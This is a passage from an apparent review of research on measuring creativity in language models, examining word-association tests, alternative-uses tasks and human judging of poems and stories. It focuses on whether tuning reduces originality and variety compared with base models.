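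Qiu and Hu found that leading models scored about as well as a general sample of Americans but below professional actors. Across 30 models, PACE rankings correlated at .74 with rankings for creative writing on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. PACE rankings correlated nearly as strongly, at .66, with the site's overall rankings, so PACE might be measuring how good a model is in general.

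### Do the scores predict creative work by models?

To separate creativity from general ability, Schapiro and colleagues gave the DAT, PACE and the RAT to tuned models from ten developers, 55 in all. They compared the scores with seven benchmarks:

- Three cover creative writing. Chatbot Arena uses people's votes, while EQ-Bench and Mazur use language models as judges.
- Hivemind and NoveltyBench cover variety across samples.
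- Kombine asks for analogies and new concepts that combine unrelated things.
- LiveIdeaBench asks for research ideas based on a single keyword.

They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They used a straight line to predict each benchmark's scores from MMLU-Pro, then correlated the test scores with the part of the benchmark scores that the line did not predict. In each table cell, the first number is the raw correlation and the second is the correlation after removing general capability. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < .05).

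| Benchmark (models in raw correlation) | DAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena writing (54) | .49* / .39* | .71* / .41* | .62* / .15 |
| EQ-Bench writing (35) | .76* / .53* | .71* / .30 | .44* / .08 |
| Mazur writing (21) | .61* / .68* | .76* / .52* | .51* / .28 |
| Hivemind variety (25) | .30 / −.01 | −.05 / .07 | −.24 / −.12 |
| NoveltyBench variety (27) | .06 / .08 | .10 / .17 | −.02 / −.01 |
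| Kombine (20) | .69* / .32 | .70* / .22 | .58* / .14 |
| LiveIdeaBench (28) | .23 / .20 | .44* / .28 | .23 / .07 |

The DAT best predicted creative writing, and it was the only test that still predicted all three writing benchmarks after the researchers controlled for general capability. The RAT's correlations were no longer significant after that control, which suggests that it mostly measures how capable a model is.

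The result for the DAT depends somewhat on the embedding. The table uses an average over three embeddings. With GloVe alone, the correlations after controlling for capability were .29, .31 and .55, and only the .55, for Mazur, was significant.

Predicting creative writing scores is also different from detecting a loss of originality. The writing benchmarks give high scores to stories that people or judge models like, and preference tuning trains models on similar judgments. Tuning could therefore raise both a model's DAT score and its writing score while its answers became more alike.

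None of the three tests significantly predicted either measure of variety. Schapiro and colleagues take this to suggest that originality in a single answer may not accompany variety across samples in language models. But the comparisons include too few models to rule out a connection. For the DAT and Hivemind, the raw correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval of about −.11 to .62. Controlling for general capability leaves even fewer models, 21 for Hivemind and 24 for NoveltyBench, because some have no MMLU-Pro score.

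All of these correlations compare tuned models with each other. The sample included no base models, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the DAT tracks what tuning does to a model. The study's only direct evidence on that is the five pairs, and in four of them the DAT score and the number of different words moved in opposite directions.

### How much can a test add to general capability?

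Some benchmarks leave little for a creativity test to predict once general capability is removed. Schapiro and colleagues worked out the limit from three correlations:

- v, between the test and the benchmark
- a, between the test and general capability
- R, between the benchmark and general capability

If all three scores are on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, the best straight-line prediction of the benchmark is R times the capability score. The part left over has a standard deviation of √(1 − R²). The test's correlation with that part is

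s = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²).

For creative writing on Chatbot Arena, R is .87, so the denominator is about .49. Suppose two tests look equally good because both have a raw correlation of .6 with the Arena rankings. If the first correlates with capability at .6, its s is (.6 − .6 × .87) / .49, or about .16. If the second correlates with capability at only .2, its s is about .86.

The three correlations also constrain one another. A test that closely follows the benchmark must partly follow whatever the benchmark follows. Mathematically, a can differ from vR by at most √((1 − v²)(1 − R²)). Putting the lowest possible value of a into the formula gives the maximum value of s when R is positive:

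s ≤ v√(1 − R²) + R√(1 − v²).

A test that matched the Arena rankings perfectly would have v = 1 but an s of at most .49, because it would also copy the rankings' strong dependence on capability. A test with a raw correlation of only .49 could in principle have an s of 1, if it were uncorrelated with capability and captured everything else in the rankings. The test with the highest raw correlation is therefore not necessarily the best creativity test.

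The RAT did poorly because its scores rise and fall with capability, not because of this limit. Given its raw correlation of .62, its correlation after controlling for capability could have been as high as about .99, but it was only .15.

### Requiring the words to fit a cue

Nakajima and colleagues designed the conditional DAT to add a requirement of appropriateness, which the original DAT lacks. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but all associated with a cue word. Given the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash began its list with "fragmentation", "diversity", "harmony" and "whole".

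The test has two scores. Novelty is the average distance between the words, as in the DAT. Appropriateness is 100 × (1 + the cosine similarity between a word and the cue), averaged over the words, so a set of words with no similarity to the cue scores 100. A model passes what the researchers call the appropriateness gate if its average appropriateness is significantly above that of random nouns. The researchers then use novelty alone to rank the models that pass.

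The gate blocks random lists but is easy to pass, and all 15 models passed it at every temperature. Once a model has passed, it gains nothing by choosing words that fit the cue better, and it may lose novelty, because words close to the same cue tend to be close to each other. For "rock", the words "stone", "cliff" and "pebble" fit well but are similar. Adding "guitar" and "cradle" makes the list more varied, though both fit the cue less closely.

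Smaller models built for speed generally scored higher on novelty and lower on appropriateness, while larger and more advanced models showed the reverse. No model family scored highest on both. The group that looks more creative therefore depends on how much weight appropriateness gets, and the official ranking favours the smaller models because differences in appropriateness above the gate don't affect it. Nakajima and colleagues tried to measure how people balance the two, but they had only 99 usable lists from 11 volunteers and treat that comparison as exploratory.

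Novelty rankings here also depend on the choice of embedding. Rankings based on SBERT, GloVe and fastText agreed closely, with correlations of .87 to .96, but rankings based on BERT did not correlate significantly with any of them. The researchers suspect that BERT's embeddings are concentrated in a few directions, which makes cosine similarity less reliable.

Schapiro and colleagues tested the conditional DAT in their validation study, and its main score didn't significantly predict any of the seven benchmarks. At temperature 1.5 it did correlate with NoveltyBench at .41, but this was one of many comparisons and was no longer significant after controlling for general capability. Appropriateness alone predicted creative writing better, correlating with the Chatbot Arena rankings at .50, and at .33 after controlling for capability.

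Nakajima and colleagues suggest that larger size, instruction tuning and safety training make models favour appropriate, predictable words over novel ones. They found some support for this when they raised the temperature. Novelty stayed fairly flat in Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, but rose more in several smaller models. If tuning had removed unusual words from a model's likely answers, a higher temperature might not bring them back.

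However, the models also differ in size, design and training data, and any of these could produce the same pattern. Schapiro and colleagues' five pairs don't resolve this, because the ordinary DAT has no cue for the words to fit. Nakajima and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and propose testing it by giving the conditional DAT to base and tuned versions of the same model with the same sampling settings.

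## Does the alternative uses task detect a loss?

The AUT, unlike the DAT, lets raters judge appropriateness as well as originality. Researchers have given the test to many language models, but nearly always to compare a tuned model with people. Such a comparison can't show what tuning changed, and the usual scoring can miss repetition altogether.

### How tuned models score against people

In *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022) compared 42 students in Amsterdam with 144 runs of OpenAI's GPT-3. Both gave creative uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. The researchers gave the students two minutes per object and prompted GPT-3 for nine or ten uses. Two judges, who didn't know which answers came from the model, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness and surprise.

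The students' answers were somewhat more original and slightly more surprising, while GPT-3's were more useful. In both groups, the more original answers tended to be less useful, with correlations of −.56 for the students and −.61 for GPT-3. For the tin can, the students' uses covered more categories relative to the number of answers.

Later models have scored higher, but this result probably doesn't measure a model from before tuning. Stevenson and colleagues name the model only as davinci-002 and don't say how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI didn't release a base model called davinci-002 until 2023, so they probably used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained with supervised fine-tuning. They also picked the model, prompt and settings that did best in pilot runs, whereas the students got minimal instructions. A later chatbot's higher score could therefore reflect a larger model,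 a different prompt or different judges as easily as a different kind of tuning.

By 2025, tuned models were scoring above the average person on originality. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave the AUT to 14 models, asking for 100 uses of an object at a time. They scored originality with the online service that hosts Ocsai and converted the scores to percentiles among 151 people. The models' averages ranged from the 66th percentile for Gemini Pro to the 78th for GPT-4o.

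Those figures come from a prompt that invited silly or strange ideas. When the prompt asked for practical and feasible uses instead, GPT-4o's average fell to the 61st percentile. That 17-point drop is larger than the 12-point gap between the best and worst models. A base model may respond similarly to both prompts, so comparing it with its tuned version could measure how well each one follows instructions.

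Haase and colleagues found no significant change in originality since a test of GPT-4 in March 2023. The average score rose from 3.22 to 3.67 on a five-point scale, but the comparison covered only five objects, which may explain why the difference was not significant.

They report that only 3 of 1,061 model responses (0.28%) scored as high as the top 10% of people, and conclude that people are about 36 times as likely to produce a standout idea. But 14 models asked for 100 uses at a time would have produced far more than 1,061 uses, so each "response" appears to be a whole list. A list with five brilliant uses and 95 ordinary ones would probably get an ordinary score. The figure therefore suggests that few lists were outstanding throughout, but it doesn't show how often a model produces an outstanding idea.

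Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, looked at the spread of scores as well as the average for the 81 ChatGPT-4o chats and 81 students in the experiment on shoes and forks described earlier. Each chat's average originality fell between 1.93 and 2.07 out of 5, while the students' averages ranged from 1.57 to 2.44. The standard deviation was 0.03 for the chats and, judging from the figures for the two halves of the student group, about 0.11 for the students.

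List length explains some of this difference. ChatGPT-4o's lists were 2.8 times as long as the students', and an average of many scores varies less than an average of a few. If the scores in a list were independent, lists of that length would have reduced the students' standard deviation to about 0.06. The chats' standard deviation was still only half of that.

### One person or a hundred?

Even the remaining difference is hard to interpret. The 81 chats came from one model, so they differ mainly through the random choice of tokens, while students differ in what they know, what they have done and how hard they try. The human equivalent would be to give one student the test 81 times, wiping the student's memory after each attempt. That is impossible, so we don't know whether ChatGPT-4o repeats itself more than a single person would.

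Sampling a model 100 times is therefore not equivalent to testing either one person or 100 independent people. Extra runs make the estimate for that model and prompt more precise, but they add no information about other models. Stevenson and colleagues accounted for the similarity between answers from the same run in their statistical analysis, but they still counted 144 runs of one model as 144 respondents.

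Whether a test of tuning penalizes a model for repeating itself depends on the unit scored. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each name one use for a paper clip in 100 separate runs. The tuned model suggests bending the clip into a plant marker, which 2% of people list, in 90 of its runs. Every other answer from either model is a use that 20% of people list. A researcher scores the answers with Olson and colleagues' rarity points, which run from 0 for common uses to 3 for the rarest.

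| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in 100 runs | 20 uses, five times each | plant marker 90 times, two other uses five times each |
| Average points when people are the comparison set | 0 | 1.8 |
| Average points when the model's own 100 answers are the comparison set | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The tuned model easily outscores people when its ideas are scored against human answers, because its most common idea earns two points every time. That idea earns nothing when scored against the model's own answers, where its frequency is 90%. Both scores are correct, but only the second reflects the loss of variety.

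Putting people and model runs into one sample doesn't solve the problem, because the score then depends on how many runs the researcher adds. If two of 100 people and all five added runs list the plant marker, its frequency is 7 in 105, or 6.7%, and the answer earns one point. If the researcher adds all 100 runs, 90 of which list it, the frequency is 92 in 200, or 46%, and the answer earns no points.

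As with the DAT, scoring each list separately hides repetition between runs. A model that writes ten uses in one run can avoid repeating the earlier ones, but it has no record of its other runs. Stevenson and colleagues also used frequency and presence penalties, which make words less likely once they have appeared in the text. These penalties discourage repetition only within a run.

### Comparing pools of answers

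Researchers can test whether a model repeats itself more than people repeat one another by comparing a pool of its answers with a pool of human answers. The human pool is essential because people also give similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that in research on uniformity generally, a similarity score means little without a baseline.

An early comparison, *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024), found that evaluators rated AI-generated uses as more original and more feasible than people's. People's answers were more varied by one measure, distance from the group's centre in embedding space, but two others, cosine distance and balance, showed no significant difference. The evaluators also rated longer answers as less original, whereas automatic scorers are biased towards wordy ones.

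#### Crowding

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, measured crowding, which is the average similarity between two answers from the same source on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated a diversity ratio:

ρ = (1 − model crowding) / (1 − human crowding).

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a lower ratio means that they are more alike.

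In the human pool, 109 people gave 3,047 uses for five objects. Azad and Baten sampled people first and then took one use from each, so that the most prolific people wouldn't dominate. They also collected 50 answers per object from each of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All three models had ratios below 1 when similarity was measured with embeddings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.31, so its answers were on average less than a third as far apart as people's. This ratio and the reported difference in crowding imply average semantic distances of roughly 0.25 for Claude and 0.80 for people.

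The gap was much smaller when Azad and Baten grouped answers by the underlying use and measured crowding as the probability that two answers name the same use.

| Model | Diversity ratio for underlying uses |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.715 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.866 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.938 |

Differences in wording may explain part of the discrepancy. The human answers ranged from fragments such as "As a doorstop" to complete sentences, and embeddings may place differently worded answers far apart even when the ideas are close. A model that phrases every answer the same way does not get this increase in measured distance. The grouped results are therefore better evidence about ideas, and they still show considerable repetition. Claude's ratio implies that more than 28.5% of pairs of its answers named the same use. The figure would be 28.5% if no two people had ever named the same use,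 but some did.

The ratio also depends on how researchers prompt and sample the model. Raising the temperature increased it for all three models. Azad and Baten also tested the models on stories and slogans. Giving the model a different personality in each prompt increased the ratio in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, all except GPT-5.4 on the AUT.

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, found that a simple instruction can also help. They built pools of 150 separate answers from each of three recent models, and in one condition asked for a response that would stand out from others the same task might produce. Across uses, slogans and stories, this raised the average semantic distance by 0.04 to 0.06, and automatic quality scores rose too. The experiment had no human pool, so it can't show how much of the gap with people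 the instruction would close. But it suggests that the models can produce some of the answers missing from their usual output. A drop in variety after tuning could likewise be a change in what a model does by default rather than a loss of ability.

#### Coverage

Crowding measures how close a model's answers are to each other, but not which human ideas they miss. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, addressed this with 4,000 uses for a rope suggested by people. They repeatedly drew two separate samples of equal size from these human answers, one as a reference and the other to compare with the model's answers. They placed all the answers in the same embedding space and drew a neighbourhood around each reference answer. The radius was the median distance from a reference answer to its 15th-nearest neighbour.

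Coverage is the share of reference answers that have at least one model answer in their neighbourhood. The in-boundary rate is the share of model answers that fall in at least one neighbourhood. In an example from the study, the human answers are "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". The model's answers are "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". Every human answer except "Wear it as a belt" has a model answer in its neighbourhood, so coverage is 3/4. "Use it as a lash" falls in no human answer's neighbourhood, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

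Yang and colleagues tested five tuned open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the averages for the rope.

| Source of answers | Coverage | In-boundary rate |
|---|---|---|
| Models at temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.971 |
| Models at temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.917 |
| Second human sample | 0.889 | 0.900 |

At temperature 1.0, more than nine in ten model answers resembled a human answer, but together they covered only half of the human answers. Qwen2.5 7B was the extreme case at temperature 0.3, where 99.6% of its answers were close to a human answer but covered fewer than 10% of the human answers. The models most often missed human answers that were very different from the others. Pooling answers from several models increased coverage, but by less with each model added, and the pool still covered less than the second human sample did.

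The size of the gap depends on the radius. On average, the models' coverage was 40% of the human sample's, but 21% with a smaller radius and 60% with a larger one. A check by two people and two language models supports the basic measure. They judged 77% of the matched pairs of human and model answers clearly similar, compared with 23% of the pairs too far apart to count as a match.

Two features of the prompt may have affected the gap. It asked for feasible uses in no more than five words, which may have discouraged more unusual ideas. But it also asked for lists without repeats, which should have produced more variety than asking for one answer per run would.

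Coverage has a more basic limitation as a measure of originality, because it leaves out ideas that people didn't have. A good new use for a rope would fall outside every neighbourhood, and so would a nonsensical one. If tuning made a model stop producing either kind, its in-boundary rate would rise, but its coverage might not change.

#### Expanding the range of ideas

Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, kept each list together instead of pooling individual uses. They had 481 lists of uses for a brick or a knife from 241 people. For each one, they generated a matching list with GPT-5-mini that had the same number of uses.

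Their measure, EDGE, scores how far an answer departs from the familiar groups of ideas in a sample. It averages how isolated the answer is from dense clusters of answers and how poorly it fits any single cluster. Grinding up a brick to make dye would score well because it is far from the usual ideas about building and weighing things down. So would stacking bricks for a giant game of Jenga, because it falls between those ideas. A list's score is the average score of its uses.

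Moon and colleagues repeatedly mixed 120 human lists with 120 from GPT-5-mini and scored them together. In the median draw, the human lists scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher. To check that this result wasn't specific to one model, they also compared people with 66 models, each contributing one list of ten uses for a brick. People scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher.

Taking one list from each model is the closest equivalent to testing a group of people, because each list comes from a different system. But the 66 models are less independent than 66 strangers, since many were trained on similar text and some on other models' outputs.

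Moon and colleagues scored all the AUT lists for originality with an automatic system trained to predict human ratings. Among people, lists with higher EDGE scores tended to get higher originality scores, with a standardised slope of .45. The slope was −.11 among GPT-5-mini's lists and about zero for the 66 models. A rise in a model's AUT originality score therefore doesn't imply that its answers have become less familiar, although that would be a reasonable inference for a person.

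### The missing comparison of base and tuned models

All these pools came from tuned models. If a tuned model's answers are more alike than people's, tuning may have caused the whole difference, or the base model's answers may have been just as alike. No published study appears to have given the AUT to base and tuned versions of the same model and compared both the originality and the variety of their answers.

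In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) gave AUT prompts to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. However, their aim was to compare the models' internal activity with brain scans of people doing the same task, and they sampled four answers per prompt, which is too few to measure repetition well.

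Their set of models would still suit a controlled test, because it includes three versions of the tuned Llama model that were trained further on the same creativity data. One was trained with SFT, one with standard DPO, and one with a form of preference tuning that rewards novelty, surprise, diversity and quality. Comparing many separate AUT answers from each version could show whether preference tuning reduces variety more than SFT does, and whether a different reward prevents that reduction. It couldn't show what the original tuning did, because all three versions started from the tuned model.

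Experiments that alter a tuned model without retraining it hint that originality ratings on the AUT can miss changes in how similar a model's answers are to one another. In the CreativityNeuro study described in the previous section, human raters found AUT answers more original but less useful after Schapiro and colleagues strengthened selected weights. Activation steering brought no reliable gain in originality, but it reduced the similarity among each model's answers by 6.6%, compared with 2.4% for strengthening the weights.

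AUT studies lack base models partly because base models are hard to test fairly. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) compared models after SFT, DPO and RLVR on open-ended prompts other than the AUT, but left base models out of that comparison. Base models need special prompts to give coherent answers, and the difference in prompts would have confounded the results.

A researcher could give the base and tuned models the same text to complete, such as several objects with example uses followed by a new object. But the examples may steer the answers, and the format may suit the base model better than the tuned one. The base model will also stray from the task more often. If the researcher keeps its irrelevant answers, many of them will score as original because they are rare. Discarding them removes that error, but the base model's score then covers only the runs in which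 it stayed on task. A fair test would have to report how many answers were discarded from each model and compare equal numbers of valid answers.

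## Can human judges detect a loss?

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with creativity tests by asking people how original finished poems or stories are, because readers can reject nonsense and recognise clichés. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) used human judges to compare a base model's poems with those of its tuned versions, and the base model won every comparison for originality. The strength of this evidence depends on who judged the poems and how they chose the winners.

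### Consensual assessment

The standard way to have people judge creative work is consensual assessment, which the American psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Her premise was that people who know a field share an unspoken sense of what is creative in it, so researchers can measure creativity without first defining it. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, give these rules:

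- Judges must know the field well enough to have formed their own standards, though they needn't be able to produce such work themselves.
- They work alone, without training, discussion or a definition of creativity.
- They rate the works relative to each other instead of comparing them with the greatest works in the field.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order, because a shared order could make judges agree for reasons unrelated to the works.
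- If the task is new, judges also rate technical skill and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal. Researchers can then check whether judges call a work creative merely because they like it.

The researchers then measure how well the judges agree. If the ratings of n judges have an average correlation of r with each other, the reliability of the panel's average rating is

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

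The panel's reliability is an estimate of how closely its average ratings would correlate with those of another panel of the same size and kind. With ten judges and an average correlation of .3 between pairs of judges, the reliability is (10 × .3) / (1 + 9 × .3), or about .81. Researchers usually accept .70 or more.

| Number of judges | Reliability if r = .30 | Reliability if r = .12 |
|---|---|---|
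| 1 | .30 | .12 |
| 5 | .68 | .41 |
| 10 | .81 | .58 |
| 20 | .90 | .73 |
| 106 | .98 | .94 |

Hennessey and colleagues treat agreement as proof of validity, and count a work as creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is. But as the last row shows, a large enough panel reaches high reliability even when any two of its members barely agree, so their argument depends on the judges being suitable.

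### Experts or ordinary readers?

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether ordinary readers can replace experts. They had 10 published poets and 106 college students rate the creativity of 205 very short science-fiction poems, each written by a student in ten minutes. For panels of ten, reliability was .80 among the poets and .58 among the students, which implies an average correlation of about .3 between two poets' ratings and .12 between two students'.

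All the students together had a reliability of .94, higher than the poets', so they were the better panel if agreement is the only criterion. But their average ratings correlated with the poets' at only .22, or about .24 after correcting for measurement error. The two groups had stable but different ideas of what makes a poem creative.

Poetry may be unusually hard for novices to judge. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) review studies in which novices agreed closely with critics about films, and agreed with experts more about short stories than about poems. They conclude that it isn't clear when expertise is vital. Hennessey and colleagues suggest that judges should know at least as much as the people whose work they rate, but report that novices can learn experts' standards. In one study, after novices saw 16 drawings with experts' ratings, their own ratings of other drawings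 correlated with experts' at .91.

Ordinary readers may be better at recognising novelty than quality. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 experiment by Lamb and colleagues with 90 poems. A third came from the leading magazine *Poetry*, a third from magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and a third from a beginners' forum where nobody had praised them. Lay judges' ratings of quality correlated negatively with the prestige of the source (−.33), so they tended to prefer the beginners' poems. Novelty was the only one of nine criteria on which their ratings correlated positively with prestige (.38). Prestige is an imperfect measure of quality, but the contrast suggests that readers can find a poem novel without liking it.

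### The poetry contests

West and Potts found a similar split in poems by language models. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with two tuned versions. Meta's own, Llama-Instruct, had gone through SFT, DPO and training on its own best answers. The other, Tulu-Full, had gone through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. (In the same study, the tuned models also picked less random numbers and played games more predictably.)

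Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, West and Potts took five random poems from each of the three models and ran contests among these 15 for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. People recruited online chose between random pairs of poems, with 60 comparisons per contest and 720 in all. West and Potts then used a statistical model to rank the poems from these choices, and the language model that wrote the top poem won the contest.

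| Contests won (of 4) | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Among the poems about coffee, a base model's poem that begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" won for originality, and a tuned model's poem that begins "Rich aroma fills the air" won for pleasantness.

Averaged over the four topics, a poem's rank for originality correlated with its rank for preference at −.08, and pleasantness correlated with preference at .34. West and Potts suggest that tuned models may favour pleasantness over originality because developers tune them on people's preferences.

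Each of these correlations has a margin of error of about ±.26 if the poems are treated as independent, so originality could have a weak positive or negative relationship with preference, while pleasantness probably has a positive one. *Creativity Benchmark* found a similarly weak link between originality and preference when comparing whole models. The models' originality scores on a task about reusing and improving things correlated at .33 with people's preferences for their marketing ideas, which was not statistically significant.

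#### What four wins can support

If each of the three models were equally likely to win, the base model would have a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests. Its wins are therefore unlikely to be due to luck, even though each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average.

But a contest decided by the single best poem also favours a model whose poems vary more. Suppose all three models' poems were equally original on average, but the base model's originality scores had twice the standard deviation of the others'. If the scores followed a normal distribution and the judges made no mistakes, the base model would write the most original of the 15 poems about 70% of the time and win all four contests about 24% of the time. It would also write more of the least original poems, but those don't affect the result.

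West and Potts chose this format because people usually judge art by its best examples. That makes sense for a poet who will generate many drafts and keep one, but someone who reads only the first poem needs to know the average. They report which model won each contest but not the average originality of each model's poems.

The contests also depart from consensual assessment in ways that could affect the result. The judges were ordinary online participants, and West and Potts don't report how well the judges agreed with each other. Students agreed little with poets in the earlier study, so a panel of poets might have picked different winners. The judges did compare poems with each other, and rating each quality in a separate task made it less likely that liking a poem would affect judgments of its originality.

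Judges also compare a poem with what they have read before, which by 2025 could include chatbots' poems. Few people read text from base models, so a base model's style may look fresh partly because it is less familiar. This freshness is still originality relative to existing text, but it could fade if base models became popular.

The contests can't show which stage of tuning made the difference, because both tuned models had gone through several. In their other experiments, West and Potts used versions of Tulu trained with SFT alone and with DPO, but they didn't use them in the human contests. Including them would have helped separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT.

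### Comparing averages instead of winners

Schapiro and colleagues modified tuned models to make their answers more creative. Their CreativityNeuro experiment shows how to compare averages. They recruited 30 people for each combination of six models, two tasks and two methods of modification, or 720 people in all. Each person rated ten answers on sliders from 0 to 100, five from the original model and five from the modified one. The answers came in random order, and nobody knew which model had written them.

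Some people give nearly everything a high score, while others use the whole scale. To correct for this, Schapiro and colleagues subtracted each person's average from that person's ratings and divided by the person's standard deviation. Strengthening selected weights raised the adjusted originality ratings of uses for everyday objects by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random answer from the modified model would be rated more original than one from the original model about 60% of the time. The increase was statistically significant in four of the six models.

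A study of tuning could use the same design with base and tuned versions of a model, but it would need more answers. Schapiro and colleagues used only 20 answers from each version of a model per task, and their statistical tests treated each rater as an independent sample. Extra raters make the estimates for those 20 answers more precise, but they can't show whether another 20 would get similar ratings. The paper also reports ten ratings per answer, but thirty people each rating 10 of 40 answers gives an average of only 7.5 per answer.

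### The repetition that judges don't see

If a judge sees one poem from each model, a model that writes the same excellent poem every time will score as well as one that writes a different excellent poem every time. Adding judges doesn't help if each one still sees only one poem per model.

West and Potts print the five coffee poems entered for Llama-Instruct, and all five contain the phrase "lifting fog". Three begin "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". Four of the model's five sleep poems begin "Softly darkness". Elsewhere, the paper attributes one of these coffee poems to Tulu-Full, so it isn't certain which tuned model wrote them. One of the five coffee poems won its contest for pleasantness, and the format did not penalize it for resembling the other four.

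Some judges may have noticed the repetition, since about two in seven random pairs would contain two poems by the same model. But one of that model's poems has to win such a pair, so noticing the repetition can't lower the model's standing relative to the others.

Consensual assessment would make the repetition easier to notice, because each judge rates every poem, but it still wouldn't measure it properly. A judge might find the first "lifting fog" original and the fifth tiresome, so the ratings would depend on how many poems each model contributed. The same problem arises when researchers pool people's and models' answers to the AUT.

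Judges therefore need a separate question about the whole set of outputs. Snapshot scoring comes close because it gives a whole AUT list one mark, but each list comes from a single run, so the mark doesn't measure variety across runs. In *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), expert creative writers read a dialogue and rated how far it would inspire diverse responses. Their ratings describe the prompt rather than the variety of any model's actual answers.

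No published study appears to have shown judges whole sets of answers from base and tuned versions of the same model. Each judge could read ten unlabeled poems from each version on the same topic and say which set contains more different ideas. The judges would also need to rate quality, because ten nonsensical poems can differ greatly from each other. *Death of the Novel(ty)* separated quality from novelty for individual phrases by asking annotators whether each one made sense, sounded natural and was novel. A different group should rate the originality of single poems, so that seeing repetition in a set doesn't affect those ratings.

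This would take a lot of time, since a judge has to read 20 poems to make one comparison. The sets also couldn't be too large. Cseh and Jeffries know of no study of consensual assessment that has tested how many works a judge can compare effectively at once.

### Expert judgments of fiction

Four-line poems leave little room for plot or character, so researchers have also asked experts to judge longer fiction. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues worked with eight creative writing experts to design 14 yes-or-no tests, grouped under the Torrance categories of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words, 12 by professional writers and the rest by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts assessed each story.

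The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the models' averages ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 30% for Claude. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests and more strongly on the total number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of .69. Giving judges a checklist departs from Amabile's method, but it makes the reasons for a low score easier to see. GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models to pass the originality tests, although Claude did better in the other categories.

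The models are now several generations old, and the gap may partly reflect the prompts. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) notes that Chakrabarty and colleagues used one-sentence premises, and suggests that its own richer premises and prompts may explain why its models wrote with more depth. Each group of four stories shared a plot, with one story by a professional and one by each model. The experts could therefore judge how originally a model told a story, but not whether it would keep choosing the same plot.

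A later study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), tested whether further training could change experts' verdict on AI writing. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading creative writing programmes, competed with three language models to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers and 131 ordinary readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

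When the models had only a prompt, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62%. The ordinary readers preferred the AI passages in both conditions. They mostly mentioned flow and clarity, whereas the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

The reversal shows that further training on books can change the features experts object to, so those features aren't unavoidable in language models. It doesn't show that originality recovered, because the judges rated writing quality and faithfulness to an author's style, and a perfect imitation of a famous author could score highly on both without being original. The experiment also had no base model, so it doesn't show that preference tuning caused the earlier weakness.

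### Telling judges that a machine wrote it

Even accurate information about an author can change a judge's ratings. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. Some received the artists' real ages, some received false ages and others received none. Both groups that received ages gave higher creativity ratings than the group that didn't. Only 6 of the 33 judges who were asked said they had considered age.

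The same design would work for AI authorship. Researchers could show the same poem to three groups, labelled as human-written for the first, labelled as machine-written for the second, and unlabelled for the third. Any difference in the ratings would come from the label.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment gives weaker evidence because they revealed the authorship only after the judging. In interviews, 21 of the writers learned that they had preferred AI passages. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, while others distinguished between how people and machines create. The interviews show that knowing the author changes how experts justify their judgments, but not how much a label would have changed the ratings.

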